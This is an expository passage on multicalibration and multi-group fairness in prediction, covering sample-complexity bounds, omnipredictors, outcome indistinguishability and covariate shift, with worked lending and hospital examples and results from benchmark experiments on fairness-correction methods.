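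A case with 20 possible scores, spaced 0.05 apart, illustrates the improvement from ε⁻⁴ to ε⁻³. The methods from 2022 and 2023 set the same limit on a group's size-weighted error at every score. For 20 errors to add up to at most 0.05, each must be at most 0.0025, and estimating a share that precisely takes about 1/0.0025², or 160,000, examples. But a score that only one applicant in 20 receives contributes less noise to the total. With 8,000 applicants, each score has about 400 people, enough to estimate their repayment rate to within about 0.05, so the average gap over all the scores is also about 0.05. In general, there are 1/ε scores and each needs 1/ε² people, which makes 1/ε³ in total. An algorithm from 2025 uses this fact, and Collina and colleagues adapted it to learning from a fixed sample.

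### Why no method can do better

To show that order ε⁻³ is also necessary, Collina and colleagues construct data on which a predictor can be multicalibrated only if it is accurate for nearly everyone. The data contain m equally common kinds of applicant, numbered from least to most likely to repay. The learner knows the repayment probabilities of the odd-numbered kinds. Each even-numbered kind has either the same probability as the kind before it or a slightly higher one, by an amount of order 1/m, and a hidden list of yes-or-no entries determines which.

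Among people with a score of 0.5, the score is too high for everyone below a certain step and too low for everyone above it, because the probabilities rise along the staircase. If the class contains the group "everyone below that step", the errors for group members with this score are all overestimates, so they can't cancel. A class with one such group for every step would therefore detect any inaccurate predictor.

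That class would have m groups, but the proof uses far fewer, on the order of (log m)⁴. It splits the first r steps into blocks whose sizes are powers of two. For example, 11 steps become blocks of 8, 2 and 1. A small number of groups is enough for each block size, because weighted sums of them approximate any block. On these data, the average error in individuals' scores is at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error, so a small, well-chosen class can force the learner to find the true probabilities.

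A predictor this accurate reveals the hidden list. Any two lists the construction allows differ in at least about an eighth of their entries, so a predictor close to one staircase cannot be close to another. To learn the list, the learner must tell apart repayment probabilities that differ by 1/m, which takes about m² applicants of each kind. It must do this for a large share of the m kinds, so it needs about m³ applicants in total. Since m is about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, this is on the order of ε⁻³. With 20 kinds and differences of 0.05, the learner needs about 400 applicants of each kind, or 8,000 in total.

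The best previous lower bound above ε⁻² was ε⁻²·⁵, from 2025, and it covered only predictors with fixed scores. It also applied to calibrated multiaccuracy, so even that weaker requirement can take more data than plain calibration when scores are fixed.

All these lower bounds are for the hardest data. In the earlier example, where 80% of steady renters and 20% of the other applicants repay, a lender who knows that only these two rates matter could estimate both from about 800 applicants.

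### When fewer examples are enough

Plain calibration over the whole population takes about 1/ε² examples, or 400 at ε = 0.05, because the lender only has to estimate the average repayment rate and predict that rate for everyone.

A fixed number of groups doesn't change the exponent either. With k groups, the lender can sort people into at most 2^k cells by the groups they belong to and estimate a repayment rate for each cell, using about 2^k/ε² examples in total. For three groups at ε = 0.05, that is 3,200, fewer than the 8,000 from the general result. For ten groups it can be 409,600, and the method is sure to need fewer examples than the general result only if ε is below 1/1,024.

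The larger sample requirement therefore appears only when the class grows as ε shrinks, but growth to a power of log(1/ε) groups is enough. Collina and colleagues leave open exactly how the requirement rises for classes between these two cases. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows a similar gap for predictions made one at a time while an adversary may choose the outcomes. In that setting, the total multicalibration error over T predictions is of order T^(2/3), so an average error of ε again takes about 1/ε³ predictions. The exponent for multicalibration is the same against an adversary as with a random sample, although plain calibration is harder against an adversary.

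More detailed predictions increase the number of examples needed much faster than additional groups do. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider a hospital that predicts each patient's expected length of stay, how much the stay may vary, and how lopsided the variation is. The second and third predictions only make sense relative to the ones before them. Suppose one patient will certainly stay one day and another will certainly stay two. Neither patient's stay varies, but stays vary across the pair, so a prediction of variation alone can't be calibrated both for each patient and for the pair. The solution is to calibrate among patients who share the whole set of predictions. With k linked predictions there are about (1/ε)^k possible sets, and each needs about 1/ε² patients, so the total is about (1/ε)^(k + 2).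 At ε = 0.05, two predictions take about 160,000 patients and three take about 3.2 million.

### Identical applicants with different scores

Until June 2026, every method that came close to the optimal rate produced randomized scores. These methods go through the past applicants one at a time and revise the scoring rule after each. Their guarantee holds on average over all the rules, so the finished predictor picks one of them at random for each new applicant.

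Identical applicants can therefore get different results, as they can with the random mixtures of classifiers that satisfy subgroup parity. Noarov and Roth consider this awkward for a method meant to make predictions trustworthy. An auditor who runs the same file twice may also get two different results, which makes a disputed decision hard to check.

The lender could try to fix the coin flips in advance, so that everyone with the same record always gets the same score. If every record is rare, this works, because the errors from thousands of separate draws roughly cancel. Noarov and Roth use an example with only two kinds of people to show how it can fail. Suppose that 300 applicants with one record are certain to default and 300 with another are certain to repay. The predictor chooses at random between two scores:

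| Score | Certain to default | Certain to repay | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 200 | 100 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 100 | 200 | 2/3 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose instead that applicants with the same record must all get the same score, either 1/3 or 2/3. Half of the 600 applicants repay, so giving them all 1/3 or all 2/3 results in an ECE of 1/6. Giving 1/3 to those who will default and 2/3 to those who will repay separates the two groups correctly but doubles the ECE to 1/3. The original scores were calibrated only because each score went to the right mix of applicants who would default and applicants who would repay.

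In this example the lender could estimate both repayment rates and give scores of 0 and 1. With the optimal amount of data, however, estimating rates directly for common records and fixing the coin flips for rare ones would leave out the records in between. At ε = 0.05, fixing the flips is safe only for records shared by fewer than about one applicant in 8,000, while direct estimates are precise enough only for records shared by at least one in 20. Covering the rest would take on the order of ε⁻⁵ examples, or 3.2 million.

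Noarov and Roth avoid the gap by adjusting the amount of randomness to the data. They use a first sample to set a range of allowed scores for each record. The range is narrow for a record that appears often and runs from 0 to 1 for a record that appears at most once. They use a second sample to train a randomised predictor that stays within these ranges. The algorithm then fixes the predictor's random draws, which has little effect on common records because their ranges are narrow. They use a third sample to divide the records missing from the first sample into a limited number of cells, each with its own random draw, so that the predictor also covers new records.

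The result shows that optimal data use doesn't require random scores. But it guarantees the same score only to people with identical records. Two applicants who differ in one irrelevant detail can still get different scores, because the algorithm may have fixed a different random draw for each. With 100 attributes, few applicants have identical records, so the main benefit may be that an auditor can reproduce every score.

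The number of examples that this method needs is of order

(1/ε + log|C|)/ε².

At ε = 0.05, this comes to about 8,900 examples for ten groups and 15,200 for 64 million, so a class more than six million times as large takes only 70% more data. The full theorem also has a logarithmic factor, which is between 6 and 7 here, and an unspecified constant. The figures therefore show how the requirement grows, but they aren't a recommended sample size for a lender.

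### What happens to small groups

The totals are modest partly because errors are weighted by group size, as in subgroup parity, so errors in small groups count for little. At ε = 0.05, every predictor passes the test for any group that makes up at most 5% of the population, even if it scores every member 0 and they all repay.

Richer classes soon reach this limit, because longer descriptions usually pick out fewer people. Suppose each attribute splits the population in half, independently of the others. A conjunction of four conditions then contains one applicant in 16, and a conjunction of six contains one in 64. Allowing six conditions instead of four increases the class from 64 million groups to 79 billion, but raises the number of examples given by the formula only from 15,200 to about 18,000. The increase is small because most of the additional groups have six conditions and so contain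 only 1.6% of applicants each, and at ε = 0.05 the guarantee doesn't protect any of them.

To keep the ECE within a 1% group at or below 0.05, the lender can set ε to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The formula then gives about eight billion examples, almost all of them from the 1/ε³ term. Estimating the average repayment rate of that one group to within 0.05 takes only about 400 members, and so about 40,000 applicants.

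The figure of eight billion examples comes from setting ε to 0.0005 in a general bound, and nobody has proved that protecting a 1% group takes that many. Fewer may be enough, because the smaller ε applies to every group. A group with half the population would need an ECE of at most 0.001, although the lender would accept 0.05. The matching lower bound doesn't rule this out, because it also assumes that large groups must meet the stricter limit.

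Another reason comes from the proof by Collina and colleagues, where one step limits the total error in each group and score bin to roughly the square root of the number of people there. That limit is already tighter for small groups. If the whole proof worked this way, 400 group members at each of 20 scores would be enough, for a total of 8,000 members, or 800,000 applicants, before logarithmic factors. But the step that extends the result from past applicants to new ones adds the same error for every group, regardless of size, so 800,000 is only a plausible guess until someone improves that step.

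The 2018 bound depends separately on precision (α) and group size (γ). Halving α multiplies the number of examples by 45, while halving γ multiplies it by less than three, so protecting smaller groups requires far fewer additional examples than protecting all groups more precisely. But the absolute numbers are too large to be useful. For 64 million groups, with α at 0.05 and γ at 0.01, the bound is about 260 billion examples.

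These counts include only people whose outcomes the lender knows. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues warn that if few members of a community received loans in the past, the lender may have too few examples to tell good risks from bad ones in that community. If a group makes up 1% of applicants but only 0.1% of past borrowers, the lender needs records of 400,000 loans to find 400 from that group. Past refusals can therefore leave the lender without the data it would need to learn that those refusals were mistaken.

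## Proofs about consequences: what passing richer tests guarantees

Multicalibration on a rich class takes a lot of data and computation, but it guarantees that people can rely on the scores for decisions nobody had in mind during training. Proofs of this guarantee treat the group class as a set of tests that compare the predictor's scores with actual outcomes.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

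Anyone can use a predictor to simulate outcomes. For an applicant with a score of 0.3, we flip a biased coin that lands on "repays" 30% of the time. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether a test could tell these simulated outcomes from real ones. A test A takes a person's data x and one outcome and returns 1 or 0. With y for the real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one, the predictor is outcome indistinguishable if

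|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every test A in a chosen class.

Every group gives such a test. Of the 1,000 applicants, 500 are steady renters, and the test for this group returns 1 for steady renters who repay. If everyone has a score of 0.5, the test returns 1 for 400 people with real outcomes and for about 250 with simulated ones. The difference, 150 out of 1,000 or 0.15, is again the group's share times its error. Conversely, every test defines two groups: the people for whom it returns 1 if they repay, and those for whom it returns 1 if they default. If the average score is right in both groups, the test returns 1 equally often, on average, for real and simulated outcomes.

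This makes outcome indistinguishability equivalent to multiaccuracy, up to the size of the allowed error, as long as the tests don't use the scores. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that checks a program for predicting five-year survival, and distinguish four levels of access to it. In the table, s is the size of the circuits that carry out the tests and q is the number of extra scores a test may request. The last column omits constants.

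| What the board can use | What the predictor must satisfy | Circuit size that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' files and outcomes | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Also these patients' scores | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Also scores for any other patient, real or invented | More than multicalibration | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Also the program's code | The strictest requirement | Doubly exponential in 1/ε² |

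A test with access to the scores can detect the lender who gives 0.3 to applicants with odd file numbers and 0.7 to those with even ones. For example, a test that returns 1 for anyone who has a score of 0.3 and repays will return 1 for 250 of the 1,000 applicants when given real outcomes, but for only about 150 when given simulated ones.

The jump in size at the third level is large because the factor q^(1/ε²) is about 10^30 when ε is 0.1 and q is 2. Dwork and colleagues show that something like it is unavoidable, because a test can use the predictor's scores in its own computation. Suppose the outcomes come in tiers, each harder to compute than the last but easy to compute given the answers from the tier below. A test can then use the predictor's scores on one tier to check its scores on the next. Each check is quick, but a predictor that passes all of them must be able to do the hardest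 computation. The proof assumes that there is no much faster way to count cliques, which are sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

They conclude that auditors of risk tools, such as those courts use, should be able to query the tool and not just read its past scores. The proof supports this in principle, since queries allow stronger tests. But it relies on specially constructed data, so a court can't use it to estimate how much more an auditor would find by querying a particular tool.

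### What a score means for one person

A patient either survives five years or doesn't, and we see the outcome only once. If the records contain only age and tumour shape, a score of 0.7 can mean that 70% of patients with the same record survive. This reading fails once the records include a genome, because every record is then unique. We could instead suppose that each patient has a true probability of survival, but we can't tell from outcomes alone whether all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

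Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which half the people are certain to have the outcome, the other half are certain not to, and no efficient test can tell them apart. A score of 0.5 for everyone passes every efficient test, although it is wrong by 50 percentage points for each person. On their account, a score is good if it comes from a model that nobody can refute with the available tests and data, even if the score is not the true probability.

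Two different scores for the same person can therefore both be acceptable. If the class contains only the community as a whole, for example, a steady renter could be scored 0.5 or 0.8. A richer class can rule out one of these scores, and so can new information. A genome identifies a person uniquely but doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan, while bank records might help predict it. The lender can then start from its existing scores and continue correcting them. New information can lead to large improvements only a limited number of times, for the same reason that the correction algorithm eventually stops.

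### One predictor for many users

A hospital that predicts infections may not know how people will use its scores. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, point out that a mistake does less harm when deciding whether someone may go for a walk than when deciding whether they may work in a nursing home. Future treatments may also bring risks and benefits that nobody can weigh yet.

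A loss function ℓ(y, t) states the cost of taking action t when the outcome is y. Let k(v) be the best action for someone who believes that the outcome has probability v. This action depends on the loss function but requires no further data. An omnipredictor is a predictor p such that, for every loss function in a chosen family,

E[ℓ(y, k(p(x)))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, c(x))] + ε for every rule c in a benchmark class.

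Users who treat the scores as true probabilities do about as well as they would with the best benchmark rule for their own loss function.

Suppose a bank loses 2 when it lends to someone who defaults and 1 when it refuses someone who would repay. It should lend if the score is at least 2/3. If all 1,000 applicants have a score of 0.5, the bank refuses everyone and loses 500. With the rule "lend to steady renters", it would lose only 300, because it would accept 100 defaulters and refuse 100 people who would repay. If the scores are instead 0.8 for steady renters and 0.2 for the rest, the bank makes the same decisions as the rule. Now suppose a charity loses 1 when it lends to someone who defaults and 5 when it refuses someone who would repay. It should lend at any score above 1/6. Using the same 0.8 and 0.2 scores, it lends to everyone and loses 500, whereas it would lose 600 by following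 the rule.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that a predictor multicalibrated on the benchmark class is an omnipredictor for all convex loss functions that don't change too abruptly. A loss is convex if the loss from the average of several actions is never more than the average of their losses. The reason is simplest for yes-or-no rules, because among people with a score of v, the outcome rate is v both inside and outside every group in the class. The same action is therefore best for both, so a rule that treats them differently can't do better.

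For rules with many possible actions, such as loan sizes, the proof considers the people with a given score v and takes three steps:

1. Replace the rule's actions for people who will have the outcome with the average of those actions, and do the same for people who won't. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the expected loss.
2. Multicalibration means that the rule's actions are uncorrelated with the outcome among people with the same score. The two averages are therefore nearly equal, and the rule does about as well as a single action for everyone with this score.
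3. The best single action is k(v), which users of the scores already take.

The guarantee extends to weighted sums of the benchmark rules. It can fail for non-convex losses and for rules that apply a cut-off to a rule in the class. It is only as strong as the benchmarks, so a predictor that competes with a poor class of rules may still perform badly.

The theorem covers the population as a whole, where the total loss can be low even if the loss for a minority is high. Protecting each group requires a class that contains every combination of a group with a benchmark rule. A predictor that is multicalibrated on this larger class is an omnipredictor within each group, even if the loss function differs between groups, as it might when a treatment affects older patients differently.

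### What calibration adds to multiaccuracy

Multiaccurate scores can be useless for decisions. The following example with 800 applicants shows why, using a geometric argument from the 2025 paper by Casacuberta and colleagues.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady renters | 200 of 300 repay | 100 of 100 repay | 300 of 400 repay |
| Others | 0 of 100 repay | 100 of 300 repay | 100 of 400 repay |
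| Everyone | 200 of 400 repay | 200 of 400 repay | 400 of 800 repay |

The average score matches the repayment rate among steady renters (0.75) and among the others (0.25). But half of the applicants with a score of 1 repay, and so do half of those with a score of 0, so no decision based on the score alone is right more than half the time. Guessing that steady renters repay and the others default is right for 75% of applicants.

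The threshold is 75% accuracy. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a rule in the class is right more often than that, multiaccurate scores must contain some useful information. For example, if a rule is right 80% of the time, someone who guesses "repays" with a probability equal to the score is right at least 60% of the time.

Calibration over the whole population removes this weakness. If scores are calibrated, guessing the likelier outcome is right for a fraction 1/2 + E|p(x) − 1/2| of people. This is no better than chance if every score is 0.5, but multiaccuracy prevents this when a rule in the class predicts outcomes better than chance. The rule must agree with outcomes simulated from the scores as often as with the real ones, which is possible only if the scores are far enough from 0.5. Calibration and multiaccuracy together ensure that the scores predict at least as well as the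 best rule in the class.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) extends this from guesses to other losses. If outcomes were simulated from the scores, the scores would be the true probabilities, so no rule could beat a user who chose the best action for each score. Replacing simulated outcomes with real ones leaves the user's expected loss unchanged, because the user's action depends only on the score and the scores are calibrated. A yes-or-no rule's expected loss also stays the same, because its action depends only on group membership and the scores are multiaccurate. The user therefore does at least as well as the rule on real outcomes too.

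For yes-or-no rules, this argument works with any bounded loss, convex or not. For rules with numerical outputs, calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for the losses used in linear and logistic regression. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) uses the same two comparisons and extends omniprediction to losses that depend on the individual.

Calibrated multiaccuracy also takes much less computation than multicalibration. Its algorithm alternates between correcting group averages and recalibrating the scores, and both steps lower the squared error. If the learner that searches for groups guarantees a correlation of 0.1 and the allowed error is 0.1, the known bounds are on the order of 100 searches for calibrated multiaccuracy and a million for multicalibration.

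Gopalan and colleagues left open whether calibrated multiaccuracy keeps any of multicalibration's fairness properties. It does not keep the guarantee within each group, as the earlier example with two communities of 1,000 shows. In the first community, half of the applicants with a score of 0.3 repay, and so do half of those with 0.7. In the second, 10% of those with a score of 0.3 repay and 90% of those with 0.7. The bank from before lends to everyone with a score of 0.7 and loses 900 in total. Without the scores, it would refuse everyone and lose 1,000. But 750 of the 900 comes from the first community, where refusing everyone would have cost only 500.

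### A condition that limits overconfidence

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, propose a series of requirements between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. Instead of checking each score separately, they weight people's errors by powers of the score. Degree 1 is multiaccuracy. Degree 2 adds the condition

|E[c(x) · p(x) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every group c.

This one extra condition prevents overconfidence. If the error is zero, then within each group E[p·p*] = E[p²], where p* is the true probability. It follows that

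0 ≤ E[(p* − p)²] = E[p*²] − E[p²].

Since p and p* also have the same average, the scores in a group can't vary more than the true probabilities do. If everyone in a group has the same true probability, they must all get the same score. Degree 2 therefore rules out the scores of 0.3 and 0.7 in the first community. It also ensures that the predictor's squared error is no higher than that of any function in the class.

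Errors at different scores can still cancel. Suppose a third of a group has a score of 0.2, a third 0.5 and a third 0.8, and their repayment rates are 30%, 30% and 90%. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1. They add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by the scores, so the group passes at degree 2. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.4 would accept the middle third by mistake. A test at degree 3 would detect these errors.

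Low-degree multicalibration reduces the number of examples needed most when predictions have more than two possible outcomes, such as several diagnoses. In the known bounds, this number grows exponentially with the number of outcomes for full multicalibration, but only linearly for low-degree multicalibration of a fixed degree.

### Good decisions from scores that are unfair to groups

All these ways of achieving omniprediction use some form of fairness to groups, but Casacuberta and colleagues proved in October 2026 that omniprediction does not require it. An omnipredictor can even get the average outcome of the whole population wrong.

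The proof uses the earlier example with k yes-or-no attributes, where the outcome occurs exactly when an odd number of the answers are "yes". A score of 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated on all conjunctions of fewer than k attributes, so it is an omnipredictor for that benchmark class. Raising the score to 1 for everyone who will have the outcome, and leaving the rest at 0.5, brings the average score to 0.75, although the outcome rate is 0.5.

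The new scores still form an omnipredictor because moving a score towards the true probability never makes a decision worse. A lender with a fixed cut-off makes the wrong decision about an applicant only if the cut-off lies between the score and the true probability. Moving the score closer to the truth shrinks that interval, so it can remove mistakes but not add any. The paper proves that this holds for every loss function. It also extends the example to any class for which there is a yes-or-no outcome that no function in the class can distinguish from a coin flip. A counting argument shows that such outcomes exist whenever the functions have short descriptions, though the resulting omnipredictor may be hard to compute.

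The same argument shows that scores can serve many users well and still treat groups unequally. Suppose one of the attributes is sex and the outcome is repayment, so half of the women and half of the men repay. A predictor could give 1 to women who will repay, 0 to men who will default, and 0.5 to everyone else. These scores also lie between 0.5 and the true outcome, so they form an omnipredictor. Yet they average 0.75 for women and 0.25 for men, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would accept every woman who will repay and refuse every man. Somebody would have to construct such scores on purpose, but an auditor who checked only how well they served their users would have no reason to object.

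A stricter requirement, loss outcome indistinguishability, excludes these examples. It requires the gap between a benchmark rule's loss and the user's loss to be nearly the same with simulated outcomes as with real ones. In the example with an average score of 0.75, a user who acts on the scores has a squared error of 0.125 with both real and simulated outcomes. A benchmark that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.5 with real outcomes and 0.75 with simulated ones. The gap is 0.375 with real outcomes and 0.625 with simulated ones, so the scores fail the requirement.

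Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss and the class, this requirement is equivalent to a form of calibrated multiaccuracy. They use a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. For squared error, this is a prediction of 0.5, which always has a loss of 0.25. With a neutral action as the benchmark, only the user's loss can differ between real and simulated outcomes. The gap changes by at most α, so the user's loss does too, which is a form of calibration. Any other rule's loss equals its gap plus the user's loss, so it changes by at most 2α, which is a form of multiaccuracy. Even this stricter requirement therefore permits the losses in the first of the two communities.

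Noarov and Roth show that omniprediction takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, compared with 1/ε³ for multicalibration. Methods that learn a multicalibrated predictor may therefore use more examples than they need if their only aim is omniprediction. Multicalibration coincides only with a stronger version called swap omniprediction, in which the competing rule and the loss function can differ for each score.

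### Moving to a new population

A lender may want to use its scores at a new branch before it has any outcomes there. Suppose that applicants with the same data are equally likely to repay at both branches, and only the mix of applicants differs. Let w(x) be how many times as common applicants with data x are at the new branch as at the old one. The average error at the new branch is then

E_new[y − p(x)] = E_old[w(x) · (y − p(x))].

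The right side has the same form as multiaccuracy, with w in place of a group. If the class can express w, the scores will be right on average at the new branch.

For example, steady renters make up 50% of applicants at the old branch and 90% at the new one, so w is 1.8 for steady renters and 0.2 for the others. At the new branch, 74% of applicants will repay. Scoring everyone 0.5 predicts 50%, while scoring steady renters 0.8 and the others 0.2 predicts 74%. The class doesn't have to contain w itself, because w equals 0.2 for everyone plus 1.6 for steady renters. If the size-weighted error is at most ε for both the whole population and steady renters, the error at the new branch is at most 0.2ε + 1.6ε = 1.8ε.

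The usual alternative is to estimate w for each new population and reweight the old records. A multiaccurate predictor doesn't need this step, and it covers every shift that the class can express, including unforeseen ones. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* credits a 2022 paper by Kim and co-authors with extending multicalibration to such shifts. Multiaccuracy keeps the predictions accurate only on average in the new population. For the scores to remain calibrated at the new branch, the same equation must hold separately among the people who receive each score, which requires multicalibration.

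The guarantee weakens as w grows, because small errors in a rare group matter more where that group is common. It does not cover kinds of applicants that the old branch never had. The assumption that people with the same data have the same prospects everywhere can also fail. A recession, for instance, could make applicants at the new branch less likely to repay than earlier applicants with the same records, and a richer class would not correct their scores. *Beyond reweighting* analyses studies that tested four hypotheses on deliberately varied online and offline populations, and finds that differences in the participants' recorded characteristics did not sufficiently explain the differences between populations.

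## Experiments on benchmark datasets

Many of the proofs assume perfect searches, ample data or specially constructed populations. Tests on public datasets show how the methods perform with standard software and limited data. Members of both founding teams ran the first of these tests.

### False positives across many racial attributes

Kearns's team first tried the game between a learner and an auditor on data about 1,994 American communities. The task was to identify the 30% with the most violent crime, so a classifier that marked none would be wrong 30% of the time. The researchers treated 18 attributes as protected, mostly statistics on each community's racial make-up and the incomes of its racial groups, and defined each group as a halfspace over these attributes. A false positive is a low-crime community that the classifier marks as high-crime. The most accurate classifier was wrong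 about 12% of the time, with a disparity of 0.025 in the worst-treated group that the auditor found. Removing the disparity entirely raised the error rate to about 21%.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, repeated the test and added three datasets of 396 to 2,053 people, with bar exam results, school grades and incomes as outcomes. Removing most of the disparity raised the error rate much less than removing all of it. In the communities data, the disparity fell from 0.026 to below 0.005 while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. For a group whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the data, that shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than five.

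The follow-up also tested whether fairness gerrymandering happens without anyone intending it. The researchers trained classifiers to have equal false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, then searched for halfspaces with unequal rates. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers had much larger disparities than classifiers trained to be fair on the whole class of halfspaces. On the fourth, the bar exam data, fairness on single attributes also gave fairness on the halfspaces. On the school grades data, training on the whole class removed the disparity but added two percentage points of error, while training on single attributes added more than three points and never brought the disparity below 0.002.

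The auditor used linear regression, which can miss a mistreated group. To check for this, Kearns and colleagues reduced the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested 400 halfspaces directly. Before correction, 61% of them had a disparity above 0.02. After 1,301 rounds of the game, none exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence for two attributes, but such a check is not feasible for 18. On the income data, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds. All these figures come from the classifiers' training data, so the disparities would probably be larger for new people, especially in the dataset of 396 students.

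### Correcting a face classifier without race labels

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, started from an earlier finding that commercial systems misjudge the gender of dark-skinned women far more often than that of light-skinned men. They trained a neural network on more than 200,000 celebrity photos to predict gender. They then corrected it for multiaccuracy with 855 photos from a set balanced by gender and skin colour, and tested it on another 415. The auditor searched for patterns in the network's errors using a short numerical summary of each photo. It had access to the network's scores, but not to its inner workings or to any information about skin colour. The alternative, retraining the network's last two layers on the same photos, requires full access to the network.

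| Share of faces misclassified | Original network | Corrected for multiaccuracy | Partly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

The test set contained only about 88 dark-skinned women, so mistakes on this group fell from roughly 35 to 11. After the first round of the search, the photos it flagged most strongly were of both light-skinned and dark-skinned women. After the second, they were all of dark-skinned women, so the search had found a combination of attributes that nobody had given it.

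Men's error rates rose slightly in this test and more clearly in a second one, which used 6,880 photos, 79% of them showing men. In the second test, the correction cut the error rate for women from 23.1% to 11.3% but raised it for men from 0.7% to 3.2%. At those rates, about 170 fewer women and 135 more men are misclassified. The method's "do no harm" theorem permits the increase for men because it only guarantees that a group's error rate stays within three times its old level plus a margin.

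The result also depends on how the data describe each person. The error rate for dark-skinned women was 17.0% when the auditor worked from the network's own second-to-last layer, compared with 12.5% when it worked from the separate summary. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict gender may keep less information about skin colour. A group can therefore be identifiable from a photo but not from a particular summary of it.

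In a test on income data, the researchers removed race and sex and let the auditor fit decision trees of up to five levels to the errors on 3,017 people. The error rate fell for each combination of race and sex, but much more for white men (from 24.9% to 18.3%) than for Black women (from 4.8% to 4.5%). White men had the highest error rate to begin with, so a search for large errors helped them most.

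### Finding badly served people from their errors

Lenders are often not allowed to collect data on race. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for this situation that changes how a model is trained instead of correcting it afterwards. The method alternates between training a learner and an adversary. The adversary looks for regions of the data where the learner makes large errors and gives the people there more weight, and the learner then trains on the weighted data. These regions can depend on people's outcomes as well as their attributes, for example "older applicants who repaid". A complex adversary could therefore single out individual mistakes, including wrongly recorded outcomes. On these fairly small datasets, a linear adversary worked best.

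The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random person with the outcome a higher score than a random person without it. AUC depends only on the scores' order, so it doesn't measure calibration. For the protected group with the lowest AUC, the method raised it from 0.867 to 0.881 on income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data, but lowered it from 0.674 to 0.658 on COMPAS. An older method, which protects every sufficiently large set of people whether or not a simple function can identify it, did worse on all three datasets (0.843, 0.638 and 0.572 with its original settings). Lahoti and colleagues think the older method concentrated on noisy outliers. This supports the case for protecting only groups that a bounded class of functions can identify.

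They attribute the failure on COMPAS partly to noisy records of reoffending and partly to groups that are hard to identify. A linear model predicted race from the other data with an accuracy of 0.90 on the income data and 0.94 on the law school data, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. These accuracies support the second explanation less than they appear to, because about 90% of people in the income data that Kim and colleagues used are white, so guessing "white" for everyone would be about as accurate as the model.

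### Forty thousand corrections

These early studies each tested a new method on a few datasets. Hansen and colleagues ran the largest comparison to test whether models need correcting at all, since theory suggests that large neural networks trained in the ordinary way may already be multicalibrated. On five tabular datasets with about 10,000 to 200,000 people, they trained more than 1,000 models of six types and ran correction algorithms over 40,000 times. They used the 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a 2023 family of methods based on two-player games. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" or "married, over 60", each making up at least 0.5% of the data.

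The main measure was the calibration error of the worst group. The researchers computed it with smoothed ECE, which averages over neighbouring scores instead of sorting them into fixed bins, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of bin boundaries. The table gives the results for a medical care survey of about 11,000 people.

| Worst-group error | No correction | 2018 algorithm | 2023 methods | Isotonic regression |
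|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were already well calibrated overall, and no correction reduced their worst-group error by more than chance could explain. The last three were badly calibrated, and correction helped them a great deal. Results on the other datasets were similar, except that correction also lowered the first three models' worst-group error by 0.03 to 0.07 on the mortgage data.

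The 2018 algorithm ended with the same error, 0.104, whatever model it started from, probably because the researchers allowed up to 100% of the data to be reserved for correction and the best setting here left none for training the original model. The algorithm then built a predictor from scratch, with an accuracy of 83.5%. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 83% of the time, because only about 17% of people in the survey have the outcome.

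Part of the remaining error is noise. A group with 0.5% of 11,000 people has 55 members, and if 17% of them are expected to have the outcome, the actual share will typically differ from that by about five percentage points. Even a perfect predictor would therefore seem to have a sizeable error in its worst group.

### A correction that ignores groups

Isotonic regression, the last column in the table, is an older and simpler method. It sorts people by score and replaces the scores with the values that best fit the outcomes, provided that a higher old score never gets a lower new one. If 65% of people with a score of 0.6 have the outcome, but only 61% of those with 0.7, it gives both sets the same pooled rate. It has no settings to choose and does not use group membership.

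Recalibration that gives everyone with the same old score the same new one can help every group if the model makes the same mistake for all of them. If a score of 0.9 means a 75% chance for both men and women, replacing 0.9 with 0.75 corrects the score for both. But if the score is too high for men and too low for women, no single replacement can correct both errors.

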